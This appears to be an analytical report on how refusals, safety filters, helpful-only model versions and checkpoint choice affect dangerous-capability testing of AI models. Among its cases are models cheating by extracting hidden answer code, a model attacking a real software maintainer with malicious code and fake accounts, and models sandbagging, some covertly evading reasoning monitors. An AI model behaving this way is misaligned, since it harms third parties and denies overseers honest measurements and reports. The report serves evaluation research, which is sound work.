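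The model refused much more often on practical tasks. SecureBio's ABC-Bench has three of these, in which the model works as an agent that writes code and uses biology software. *ABC-Bench* (2026) counts an attempt as a refusal if the provider's filter returns an error, or if the agent cites safety concerns and submits only a partial answer or none. On the task about DNA-synthesis screening, GPT-5.5 partly or completely refused 23% of samples, but even then it usually submitted a partly correct answer.

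A second set, called ABLE, has nine tasks that follow a protein-design project from planning to checking the results. SecureBio ran each task at least 20 times, and the model refused at high rates on most of them. In the runs without refusals, the model seemed about as good as leading rival models, but there were too few of these runs to support firm conclusions.

Some of the refusals on ABLE contained much of what the task asked for. On several tasks, the model's average score was higher than the share of runs without a refusal, so it must have earned points in runs where it refused. If only 20% of runs had no refusal, for example, those runs alone could not bring the average above 20%. In some runs the model declined, then kept using its tools and finished part or all of the task. The refusal rate therefore made the model look safer than it was.

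Three SecureBio scientists also spent about 22 hours talking with the two checkpoints. The models tended to discuss concepts and withhold practical detail, though a harmless-sounding explanation sometimes weakened their refusals. Two of the scientists specialized in areas of virology where the models refused so often that it was hard to tell how much the models knew. SecureBio didn't test jailbreaks systematically either, so it couldn't say how easily a determined user could get whatever knowledge the models were withholding.

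### Two scores for the same test

On SecureBio's pathogen test, which model looks most capable depends on whether refusals count as zero or are left out:

| Model | Questions refused | Score with refusals as zero | Score on answered questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 checkpoint | 0.1% | About 65% | About 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | Between 42% and 65% | Above 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Over 90% | Below 10% | Above 64.7% |

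SecureBio reports that the two older models scored higher than GPT-5.5's 64.7% on the questions they answered. The limits in the third column come from combining this result with the refusal rates. For example, GPT-5.4 answered 65% of the questions and got more than 64.7% of those right, so its score is at least 42% when refusals count as zero.

GPT-5.5 ranks first by one method and last by the other, and neither ranking is reliable. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the whole test might be as low as 42% if it could have answered none of the questions it refused correctly, and would be at least 77% if it could have answered them all. GPT-5.5's score falls between these figures, so the test doesn't show which model could answer more of the questions correctly. SecureBio warns readers about this in its charts by fading the points for models that refused more than a quarter of a test and adding a warning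 sign for those that refused more than 90%.

The refusal rates may not be comparable. SecureBio notes that in a separate test of refusals, GPT-5.4 was tested with OpenAI's filter on and GPT-5.5 with it off. If the same was true of the pathogen test, GPT-5.5 may have refused less only because no filter was blocking questions.

### GPT-5.6 Sol with and without refusals

Two months later, SecureBio tested the launch candidate of GPT-5.6 Sol and its railfree version. The launch candidate refused ABC-Bench's screening task outright, while the railfree version succeeded on the large majority of attempts and scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested before. The method it used was already known and would be inconvenient for an attacker, so the practical danger is smaller than the score suggests.

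Only the comparison between the launch candidate and the railfree version is properly paired. Both came from the same checkpoint and were tested with the same task and filter settings. The main difference between them was whether they refused, and the launch candidate's refusals clearly hid an ability.

The record score is weaker evidence of progress because the railfree version was compared partly with other leading models that had safeguards and also refused the task. An older model with its refusals removed might have scored just as well. Comparing the launch candidate's outright refusal with GPT-5.5's 23% would also be a mistake, because the two models may have faced different tasks. OpenAI describes the newer task as an "advanced" version of screening evasion.

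A second paired result comes from ReproBAIT, a task with little to refuse, in which an agent has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance, and OpenAI reports 85% for the railfree version. The small gap suggests that the railfree version wasn't much better at computational biology in general, which makes it more likely that its success at the screening task came from losing its refusals.

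This time, SecureBio's scientists talked with the railfree version, so refusals no longer kept them from exploring what the model knew. They concluded that it gave experts meaningful help with dual-use work but still needed human input because its judgment was limited. OpenAI adds in its summary that the model could substantially help laboratory scientists with little computing experience.

After the limited release, SecureBio also tested the model's safeguards on BioTIER, a set of prompts that includes some a model should refuse and some it should answer. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. It answered 99% of the safe ones. SecureBio and OpenAI may disagree about which prompts are too dangerous to answer. But if the model doesn't refuse a third of the high-risk prompts, it would be unwise to treat an ability as harmless just because the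 model usually refuses to use it.

### How many refusals come from the filter

Most outside researchers test models through the same service as everyone else. LatchBio's benchmark measures the refusals they encounter, using 61 "Routine" tasks, based on published research, and 46 "Red-Team" tasks, in which the attached data conceal a hazard. The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, each three times on every task.

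*BioSecBench-Refusal* reports that when the researchers simply asked GPT-5.5 to do the Routine tasks, OpenAI's filter stopped 40% of attempts and the model itself refused another 4%. Filters also caused most of the refusals in the majority of the 16 combinations.

The 4% doesn't measure GPT-5.5's own refusal rate, however, because the filter blocks some requests before the model can respond. The model refused about 7% of the attempts that got past the filter. Without the filter, it might have refused anywhere from none to all of the blocked attempts, so its own refusal rate could be anywhere from 4% to 44%. A tester would have to switch the filter off to measure it.

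The filters also seemed to react more to wording than to danger. Most combinations refused the legitimate Routine tasks more often than the Red-Team tasks, and those that refused more of one kind also tended to refuse more of the other (correlation 0.91). The Routine tasks contained more alarming words, such as "pathogen", while the hazards in the Red-Team tasks were hidden in data files. A researcher who tests capability through a public service may therefore lose results on the tasks with suspicious wording, which aren't necessarily the hardest or the most dangerous.

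The pattern was similar on a second LatchBio benchmark. The share of attempts refused was 31.4% for OpenAI's models, 24.6% for Anthropic's, 3.9% for Google's and 0.68% for xAI's. Nearly all the refusals for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google came from the companies' filters, while xAI's nine refusals came from the model itself.

Filters can also change while the model stays the same. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of high-risk prompts rose by almost 30% within three months, after Google introduced service-level blocking. Someone who tested the model's capabilities before and after that change might have concluded that it had become less capable.

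### Who gets a version that doesn't refuse

In early 2025, outside testers mostly worked with models that already had safety mitigations applied. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that its outside assessors, including the US and UK government institutes and METR, received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. An early checkpoint may have had less safety training than the finished model, but it can still refuse requests.

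By mid-2026 some testers were getting more access, including the versions OpenAI gave SecureBio. Anthropic also offers evaluators models without harmlessness training for some tests. SecureBio's policy is now to ask developers for versions without safety filters or safety fine-tuning. It discloses which versions it had for each test, and if it considers its access insufficient, it says so in its public report.

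METR received a railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol too, but it ran into a different problem. It was measuring how long a software task the model could complete, and the model cheated unusually often, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) got three very different results depending on how it scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Length of task the model completes half the time |
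|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures reliable. When it excluded the cheating attempts, the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. When a model tries to cheat, as when it refuses, the tester has no honest attempt to score, and a railfree version doesn't solve that. METR still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, but it relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR gives no separate results for the railfree version, so readers can't tell whether refusals affected the outcome.

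It is less clear what the UK's AISI received, because OpenAI says only that the institute had "early access" to GPT-5.6 Sol for its cybersecurity tests. The model scored 95% on expert-level challenges, so refusals can't have lowered its score there by more than five points. It also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts. It never finished a second simulation, but reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts. Refusals didn't stop it from completing most of the steps in those three attempts, though it could have refused one of the last ones.

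The lack of detail matters more for the tests by Irregular, a security company. GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 19 of the 197 challenges on its test of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products. OpenAI was making an inability claim, that the model fell below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, but it doesn't report which version Irregular used or whether any of the 178 failures were refusals. (OpenAI based its conclusion mainly on tests of its own.)

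### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside their offices. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, had argued for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside evaluators often tested the final checkpoint shortly before release. By then, a company may have been using the model internally for a long time.

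Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members use the company's equipment, office space and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's own staff test helpful-only models, so METR's access could include them. But companies can restrict a dangerous model to a few employees, and Anthropic hasn't made clear whether METR's team can use helpful-only models. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see.

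METR used its access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not refusals. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states METR's main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Similarly, if an embedded team did test a helpful-only model, the public might learn its conclusion but little of the evidence behind it.

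OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named four assessors:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they are investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control.
- **METR** is looking for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and plans another assessment of the company's monitoring.
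- **Transluce** is reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behavior such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on site.
- **Goodfire** is analyzing the internal workings of models during training.

The assessors can see some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including model checkpoints, source code and training data. These checkpoints could include helpful-only ones, but OpenAI doesn't specify them in its description of the access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four choices but argues that the access falls short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

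A helpful-only version would be the wrong model to test for most of this work. To find out whether a model deceives its developers, testers have to examine the model the developers use, with all its safety training. The lack of a clear promise about helpful-only models is therefore not a serious flaw in these projects, but it does mean they can't replace tests like SecureBio's, which measure how much a model could help with a weapon.

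| Tester and model or company | Date | Access | Helpful-only version included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several assessors, OpenAI o3 | 2025 | Early checkpoints and launch candidates | Unclear |
| SecureBio, GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Two checkpoints with the biological filter off | No |
| SecureBio, GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | Several checkpoints with the biological filter off | Yes |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | Final checkpoint, with its unedited reasoning | Yes |
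| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | "Early access" | Unclear |
| Evaluators working with Anthropic | 2026 | Depends on the test | Yes, for some tests |
| METR, inside Anthropic | From October 2026 | Employee-like | Unclear |
| Four assessors, inside OpenAI | From November 2026 | Checkpoints, code, data and monitoring systems, within an agreed scope | Unclear |

### The security objection

Companies have good reason to be careful about sharing helpful-only models. Anyone who stole one would have a model that helps with anything, and the model could also cause harm during testing.

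The risk of theft depends on what the thief gets. Someone who steals an ordinary model's weights can train the refusals away, as researchers have done with open-weight models, so stealing the weights of a helpful-only version mainly saves some work. Someone who steals login details can only send requests to the model, not retrain it, so access to a helpful-only version would be far more valuable to them than access to the public one. When a company already keeps a helpful-only version for its own tests, sharing it with outsiders mostly adds the risk of stolen login details.

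Testing also produces potentially hazardous information, which has to be stored securely. GPT-5.6 Sol occasionally gave SecureBio such information when its outer safeguards were off.

The clearest example so far of a test risking harm involves a model that was not helpful-only. In July 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. AISI then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic called the model's behavior "a severe form of dishonesty".

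Only Mythos 5's outer safeguards were off. It still had its learned refusals, so the incident is not direct evidence about helpful-only models. It could support the objection, since a model with no learned refusals might behave at least as badly. But it shows that keeping the refusals doesn't make a test safe. The model went too far while pursuing the task it had been given, and nobody had asked it to attack a stranger, so there was no harmful request for it to refuse.

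AISI had a milder case with GPT-5.6 Sol. Given an impossible task, the model used non-sensitive credentials to run code on an outside service, which set off a security alert at the institute. In both cases the model could reach systems outside the test. Blocking that access would have prevented the problem whether or not the model refused harmful requests.

### Ways to reduce the risk

Testers don't need a copy of the weights. METR sent requests to the railfree GPT-5.6 Sol through an API while the model stayed on OpenAI's systems. Companies can also limit how long access lasts (SecureBio had the GPT-5.5 checkpoints for a week). They can also have testers work on site in a secure environment, as OpenAI does with its embedded assessors. The EU Code allows tighter vetting and security for the least restricted version.

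A company could also remove refusals only in the subject being tested. SecureBio received a version of GPT-6 Astra with no refusals in biology. If that version still refuses to help with cyberattacks, it is less useful to a thief, and SecureBio's testing is unaffected.

For models that act as agents, the most important protection is probably to isolate the test from the internet and use simulated targets. However, some tasks depend on outside resources. Several of SecureBio's protein-design tasks, for example, let the model search the web. Testers could supply saved copies of the relevant pages or allow only approved sites, but the model might then do worse than it would for a real attacker.

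Control over the test environment can also give the developer too much influence. If all testing takes place on its systems, the developer may be able to see the questions and prepare future models for them. SecureBio guards against this by keeping some questions private and reporting only summary scores. It also withholds hazardous details from its public reports and reserves the right to change or decline a test if protections against misuse are inadequate. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information before publication, but they can't have a result removed for making the model look dangerous.

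## How faithfully a helpful-only version represents the released model

A tester who gets a helpful-only version still has to ask how well it stands in for the model people will use. If it fails a test, this is good evidence about the released model only if it has all the same abilities and uses them fully. That can go wrong in several ways:

- The helpful-only version may still refuse some requests.
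- It may accept a task and then do less than its best.
- The extra training may have damaged some abilities or added new ones.
- The extra training may have changed the model's character, for example by making it agree with users too readily, and so changed how much it helps them.

Most of these make the released model look less capable than it is, but new abilities, such as the better web browsing that OpenAI's biology version of gpt-oss learned, make it look more capable.

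### Refusals that remain

Leaving out harmlessness training doesn't always produce a model that complies, because some base models already refuse. In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful requests to three small base models and to a chat model built from each. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were reacting to the harmful content.

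Chatbot conversations, including refusals, may have leaked into the web pages used to train base models, but that can't fully explain the result. Meta's LLaMA 1 was trained on web pages collected before ChatGPT came out, and it also refused about half of the harmful requests. The rates are rough, because the researchers counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, and small changes to a prompt can greatly change what a base model writes.

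In *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026), researchers in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programs trained several base models to follow instructions, using only harmless conversations about mathematics. The models learned to follow instructions on other subjects too, but some often refused harmful requests.

The study mainly examined five existing helpful-only models. Three were Anthropic's own versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The other two, both based on Alibaba's Qwen models, were Jinx 32B and a copy of Qwen3.5 that someone had edited to suppress its refusals.

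Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often refused requests from StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful prompts, and also refused on several other tests. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 refused less, and the other three helpful-only models complied almost every time. The label "helpful-only" therefore doesn't guarantee a low refusal rate, even for models from the same company.

A low refusal rate doesn't guarantee real answers. When the researchers asked the Qwen models about topics that are politically sensitive in China, the ordinary Qwen3.5 refused 21% of the questions and gave answers that followed the Communist Party's line on another 72.5%. The edited copy refused none, but 96.5% of its answers followed the party line.

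Political censorship is a special case, and the study doesn't report anything similar in biology or cybersecurity. But a model trained to give safe completions could keep giving them after it no longer openly refuses, and its answers would then look like the best it could do.

### Changes in character

Training a model to comply with everything can change how it behaves on unrelated subjects. Researchers call it "emergent misalignment" when training on something narrow makes a model behave badly much more widely. Jinx behaved the worst of the five models. Its answers to eight open-ended questions suggested dangerous or criminal actions and expressed a wish for world domination. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much less often, and these mostly expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better.

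OpenAI's models have shown similar problems. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a helpful-only GPT-4o had a misalignment score of 7% before any further training. Training it on some kinds of harmless data raised the score up to threefold. In another experiment, OpenAI rewarded versions of o3-mini for giving wrong information or insecure code, and a helpful-only version became the most misaligned. Testers sometimes train a helpful-only version further to bring out its ability in one subject, and these results suggest that doing so could also change its behavior in ways they don't intend.

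Not all of this affects capability scores, since a model that says it wants world domination can still answer chemistry questions correctly. Excessive agreement with users is probably more of a problem. Four of the five models (all except helpful-only Sonnet 4.5) supported users who expressed delusions. In red teaming or an uplift trial, much of the help a model gives is telling people that their plan won't work. A helpful-only version that goes along with a bad plan could therefore help them less than the released model would if they got past its refusals.

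This could matter for Mythos 5, because some of Anthropic's evidence that the model recovers poorly from critical errors came from people who used a helpful-only version. Part of that weakness might come from the helpful-only training. The size of any such effect is unknown, because the study measured behavior and not scores on dangerous-capability tests.

Jinx and helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 also often expressed regret when a user asked about a harmful answer they had just given. They had learned to comply but still described compliance as wrong. This does not affect the score on a short question, but the reluctance might return partway through a long task in which a model repeatedly reviews its own work.

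To find the cause, the researchers made their own helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models by training them on some mathematics problems and examples of compliance with harmful requests. These versions developed many of the same faults, and their misalignment generally grew as training continued. The researchers saw no serious misalignment when they replaced the compliance examples with the same amount of harmless data, which suggests that those examples, rather than retraining in general, caused the problem.

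They then tried to give the models a coherent helpful-only character. They wrote a "constitution" describing how such an assistant should behave and trained the models on conversations about it. In a fuller version of the method, they also used synthetic documents based on the constitution.

Character training reduced misalignment and regret, and it made the Qwen models' political answers less censored. The models still complied with harmful requests but became better at refusing them when instructed to in a system prompt, which most existing helpful-only models had failed to do. The researchers also checked whether the misalignment was merely hidden and would return after a harmful request. It rose slightly in the models trained on the synthetic documents but stayed well below the level in other helpful-only models.

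The models also still often supported users' delusions, although their training included material meant to prevent this. They gave more misaligned answers when they could not reason first. When asked how their developers had trained them, models trained with the fuller method often described themselves as ordinary harmless assistants. These models also sandbagged more, which is a serious fault in a model meant to measure ability.

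### Sandbagging

The researchers used simple arithmetic to measure sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Each model received a goal in its system prompt, then was told that a high score would interfere with that goal. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged much more often than ordinary Opus 4.5. The ordinary model often recognized the situation as a test and ignored the incentive, while the helpful-only version reasoned that the assigned goal mattered more than accuracy. The other existing helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their ordinary counterparts, or less.

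This looks like excessive obedience. A typical knowledge test doesn't give the model a goal that conflicts with scoring well, so the result doesn't cast doubt on every test of helpful-only Opus 4.5. It is more relevant to tests of agents, where the instructions often include a role and objectives. Testers should check those instructions for anything that could make failure look useful to the model.

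This explanation fits the models trained on synthetic documents less well. They sandbagged more than the ordinary models and the researchers' other helpful-only versions, and occasionally did so without being given a goal. In those cases their reasoning mentioned an invented goal, such as getting deployed or avoiding the removal of some of their knowledge. Training on synthetic documents produced the most consistent character, but this sandbagging made the models less reliable test subjects.

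In these experiments, the models' written reasoning revealed that they were deliberately underperforming. OpenAI found that written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal this in GPT-6 Astra. It instructed Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. An AI monitor then read their reasoning on questions they had answered correctly under normal conditions but got wrong when told to underperform.

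When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagging but less than 11% of Astra's. On an internal software-engineering test, it caught none of Astra's. The first layer of the monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice missed almost all of both models' sandbagging on WMDP, even when they were not told to hide it. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

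This is evidence of Astra's capabilities rather than its tendencies. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring, and reports that Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than Sol in other tests. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag and mentioned that its reasoning was monitored, but didn't tell it to hide anything, Astra didn't hide what it was doing.

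Removing refusals doesn't prevent a model from deliberately underperforming, because deliberate mistakes are harder to recognize than refusals. During training, a grader can see that a model declined and reward it for complying instead, but a grader that rewards only compliance will also reward plausible wrong answers. To penalize a deliberately poor answer, the grader would have to know that the model could have done better, which is often what the capability test is meant to measure.

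If a developer set its threshold at 75%, Astra would score above it on WMDP when answering honestly and below it when sandbagging. Correcting for refusals would not reveal the difference.

Rewarding correct answers on similar tasks is a more direct remedy, because deliberate mistakes then reduce the model's reward. But Clymer and colleagues warned that a sufficiently advanced system might resist that training as well.

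A model that sandbags only on tests also has to recognize them. When AISI showed models real deployment data alongside synthetic copies, Claude Mythos 5 identified the real data 84% of the time and the earlier Mythos Preview 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. AISI had asked the models to tell the two apart, so this doesn't show how often they do so unprompted.

### Anthropic's check on Mythos 5

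Anthropic looked for refusals and sandbagging in a sample of 2,440 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of Mythos 5. Of these, 1,700 came from a helpful-only version taking the automated tests on known biological weapons. The other 740 came from the final model, with 500 from cybersecurity tasks and 240 from tests of AI research.

Claude Mythos Preview graded each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness, including cases in which the model only considered such behavior. It also gave a separate score for anything unusual or concerning. A researcher then read the transcripts that scored above 1 on the first scale or above 3 on the second. There were nine:

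- In two, the helpful-only version had to design DNA that would get past the screening used by DNA-synthesis companies. Its reasoning showed that it intended, for safety reasons, not to try too hard at the evasion.
- In six, the helpful-only version considered refusing a harmful or dual-use task but decided to make a proper attempt.
- In one, the model decided not to use a shortcut that would have made a program look faster than it was.

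The last case is ordinary good behavior. Even if the other eight had all been failures that should have been successes, correcting them would raise the overall success rate across the 1,700 helpful-only transcripts by less than half a percentage point.

But the average could hide a larger effect on one task. Both cases of reduced effort involved evading DNA screening, and Anthropic also saw a model consider refusing on that task. In its account of the review, Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 1,700 transcripts came from that task. If only 20 did, the two cases would be 10% of them.

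Anthropic acknowledges that this behavior adds some uncertainty to its biological assessment, but gives three reasons for thinking that the effect was small.

Anthropic argues that the model's doubts didn't lead to refusals or noticeably worse work. The model often expressed concern about a dangerous task and then helped anyway. In the two screening cases, trying harder to evade detection would have made the DNA harder to assemble, and models make similar compromises just to complete the task. Anthropic therefore couldn't tell whether the results were any worse than usual. That is a fair reading of two transcripts, but the model may still have held back. Anthropic also says the stated motive could mean the model had abilities it didn't fully use in other situations.

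Anthropic also points out that the model was quick to mention weaknesses in its work, and that experts in a red-teaming session would easily notice and overcome any hesitation. This is convincing for red teaming, where a person can ask again, but less so for the automated tests, which supplied all the helpful-only transcripts in the review. In two of the examples Anthropic published, the model warned that its design wouldn't work against modern screening. An automated grader could take such a warning as a real limit of the model's ability, even if the model had chosen not to do better.

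The remaining reason is that several of the most important results came from tasks that aren't particularly harmful, such as the crop-defense exercise and the automated tests on novel weapons, so concern about harm is unlikely to make a model hold back on them. This is probably Anthropic's strongest point. Anthropic adds that none of the tests in the review were critical to its decisions under its scaling policy. But this makes the conclusion less dependent on the helpful-only version without showing that the version represented the final model well.

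All three reasons also depend on the model revealing its intentions. A grader that reads transcripts can find reluctance that the model states or that shows in its work. OpenAI's results with Astra come from a different company's model, but they show that a transcript with no visible reluctance is weak evidence against covert sandbagging.

In another transcript, the helpful-only version recognized that it was probably taking a safety test and gave this as part of its reason for helping. Because it did the task, the test was more informative about its ability. But its willingness partly depended on what it believed about its situation, so it might hold back more in a test that looks like real use.

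Anthropic also compared how the helpful-only version and the final Mythos 5 behaved. A helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.8 investigated both models by making up scenarios, questioning the models and scoring what they did. It ran about 1,450 investigations on each. This audit was lighter than Anthropic's usual one, with a limit of 50 actions per investigation and no working computer environments.

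Anthropic found few significant differences in safety-related behavior, and the helpful-only version still very rarely took misaligned actions of its own accord. Anthropic left out measures of cooperation with misuse, since a helpful-only version is meant to cooperate. The largest changes were in the model's apparent well-being and in how well its actions matched its stated views. It tended to recognize that an AI shouldn't help with misuse but help anyway, much as Jinx and helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 did.

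The audit makes it less likely that the helpful-only version had hidden goals that interfered with the tests. It also suggests that Mythos 5 avoided the severe changes in character seen in Jinx. But the audit compared only how the two versions behaved, so it could have missed a difference in skill, such as the helpful-only version being worse at biology. Anthropic did not directly compare the two on its dangerous-capability tests.

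### Measuring whether a helpful-only model is good

In *Building Helpful-Only Large Language Models*, Ko, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to define and measure what makes a good helpful-only model. They wanted such models for training other AI systems, not for testing dangerous capabilities. A company training a model on its own safety rules may use a second model to judge the answers, but an ordinary model tends to apply the rules it has already learned.

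The paper that introduces the RAIL training method says a helpful-only model should be good at general tasks, refuse as little as possible, and judge answers fairly under different safety policies. RAIL starts with a base model and ordinary training datasets, removes examples that teach the model to refuse, and adds comparisons in which a refusal is the worse answer.

The HELP benchmark measures fair judgment using 196 pairs of answers. Each pair has one harmful but more helpful answer and one safer but less helpful answer, and the model has to pick the more helpful one. GPT-4o did so only 19% of the time, far below the 50% that guessing would give, presumably because it preferred the safer answer.

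Ko and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. One had ordinary training and one had RAIL training. They made the third by training the ordinary version further to remove its refusals, using a method from earlier research.

| Version | Refusal rate | General knowledge | School mathematics | HELP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53% | 64% | 63% | 30% |
| RAIL | 15% | 64% | 66% | 70% |
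| Ordinary, then retrained to comply | 22% | 63% | 23% | 53% |

The third version's mathematics score fell by 40 points and its score on a set of difficult open-ended questions fell from 22 to 4, but its score on the multiple-choice knowledge test hardly changed. A developer who compared the versions only on the knowledge test would have concluded that the retraining did no damage. These results come from one retraining method applied to one small model, so retraining may not always do this much harm. FAR.AI's versions of Llama 3, for example, kept their multiple-choice accuracy and lost varying amounts of quality in their written answers.

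RAIL preserved general ability much better, but its model still refused about one request in seven on tests that mix harmful prompts with harmless ones that look harmful. That is hard to describe as the "negligible" refusal rate OpenAI's framework calls for.

HELP is less useful for judging how well a helpful-only version represents the released model. It tests whether a model can recognize a helpful answer to a harmful request rather than write one. HELP scores also had a correlation of −0.93 with refusal rates across the models in the study, so in practice the benchmark adds little to counting refusals.

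RAIL also removes refusals that have nothing to do with safety, because its filter doesn't distinguish between declining a dangerous request and declining a question the model can't answer. On a test of obscure facts, the ordinary version left 20% of questions unanswered and the RAIL version only 2%. Both were right on just under 5% of the questions they attempted, so the RAIL version gave more wrong answers. In an uplift trial, a model that guesses instead of declining could mislead its users and appear less useful than the released model would.

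### Checks that would establish a match

The most direct check is to give the released model and the helpful-only version the same harmless tasks. Such tasks give no cause for refusal, so a difference in scores should reflect a difference in ability. The tasks should resemble the dangerous ones in difficulty and format, because a knowledge test can miss a large loss in other abilities, as the retrained Llama model shows. For a test of long laboratory planning, suitable tasks would be long planning problems in a harmless area of biology. A comparison of the two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol came close to this check, and they scored similarly at rebuilding published biological AI tools.

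The comparison also needs enough tasks. Suppose both versions take the same *n* tasks, *b* is the number that only the released model gets right, and *c* is the number that only the helpful-only version gets right. The difference between their scores is (*c* − *b*)/*n*. When *b* and *c* are about equal, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly

1.96 × √(*b* + *c*) / *n*

If the two versions' results differ on 10 of 100 tasks, with five in each direction, their scores are equal but the margin of error on the difference is about 6 percentage points. If they differ on 40 of 400 tasks, the margin is about 3 points. "No significant difference" on a small test therefore doesn't show that the versions match. The precision a developer needs depends on how close the dangerous-capability score is to the threshold. A possible loss of 6 points matters little if the helpful-only version scores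 30 points below the threshold, but a lot if it scores 4 points below.

Testers can also compare the versions on the dangerous test items that the released model doesn't refuse. Figures from Carleo and colleagues show how this could work. On short pieces of code, their 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on about 99% of the requests it attempted before they removed its refusals, but on only 89% of all requests afterward. The change may have reduced the model's ability. This check is limited because the items a model answers may be easier or milder than those it refuses.

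Evaluators should measure the helpful-only version's leftover refusals on the dangerous-capability test itself, and should count partial refusals. Reading the model's reasoning will catch some cases of reduced effort, as it did for Mythos 5.

Evaluators need checks for sandbagging that don't rely on the model's reasoning. One is to compare the model's scores on dangerous subjects with its scores on equally difficult harmless ones. An unexpectedly low score on the dangerous subjects could mean that the model is sandbagging, or that the developer filtered dangerous material out of the training data. OpenAI made a similar comparison to check the effect of data filtering on gpt-oss. Training the model on a few correct solutions could help distinguish sandbagging from filtering. If the score jumps after far too few examples to teach the subject, the model probably had the ability already. If the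 score doesn't move, sandbagging is less likely but still possible, because the model might resist the training.

When testers can't do all of this, they can at least run the dangerous-capability test on both versions and use the higher score, as OpenAI did for at least one of its biology tests of Astra. This protects against underestimating the released model because the helpful-only version lost abilities in training, but not against a problem that both versions share, such as sandbagging.

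## Disputes over which checkpoint was tested

Developers often keep training a model during safety testing, so the version tested may not be the version on sale. Even a checkpoint that refuses nothing can be weaker than the product because it has had less training.

### The o1 system card

OpenAI released o1 on December 5, 2024, with a system card that covered both a near-final checkpoint and the released model. Readers soon noticed that o1 did worse on several of the tests than o1-preview, the model it replaced. The analyst Dylan Patel asked what OpenAI had done to o1. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company had run some of the benchmarks on an earlier checkpoint, which followed instructions less well. Those benchmarks included the preparedness evaluations, OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities.

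Mowshowitz argued in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024) that OpenAI's system card for o1 largely reported results from a weaker model. He found this out after drafting a review of the card. On December 11 he asked OpenAI which results came from the released model, and two days later he had no substantive answer. He also couldn't tell whether anyone had tested o1 pro, a more powerful setting of the same model.

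OpenAI said it relied on the earlier results because later training had brought only incremental improvements, such as better instruction following, to the same base model. Roon added informally that the company had to write many of these cards because progress was so fast, and that the preparedness tests were meant to certify that models aren't dangerous, not to show off what they can do.

Roon's last point makes the choice of checkpoint look worse. A company that tests a weak checkpoint to show that a model isn't dangerous may miss a danger, whereas doing so for an advertisement would only undersell the product. Instruction following also matters a great deal in tests of agents, because a model that uses its tools wrongly fails tasks it could otherwise do. METR tested o1 as well and judged that about 70% of the failures were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly.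 An update that fixed only this kind of error could raise a score considerably.

Mowshowitz's title is probably too broad. Roon's remarks were mainly about the preparedness tests, and Mowshowitz extended the charge to the refusal and jailbreak tests with less evidence.

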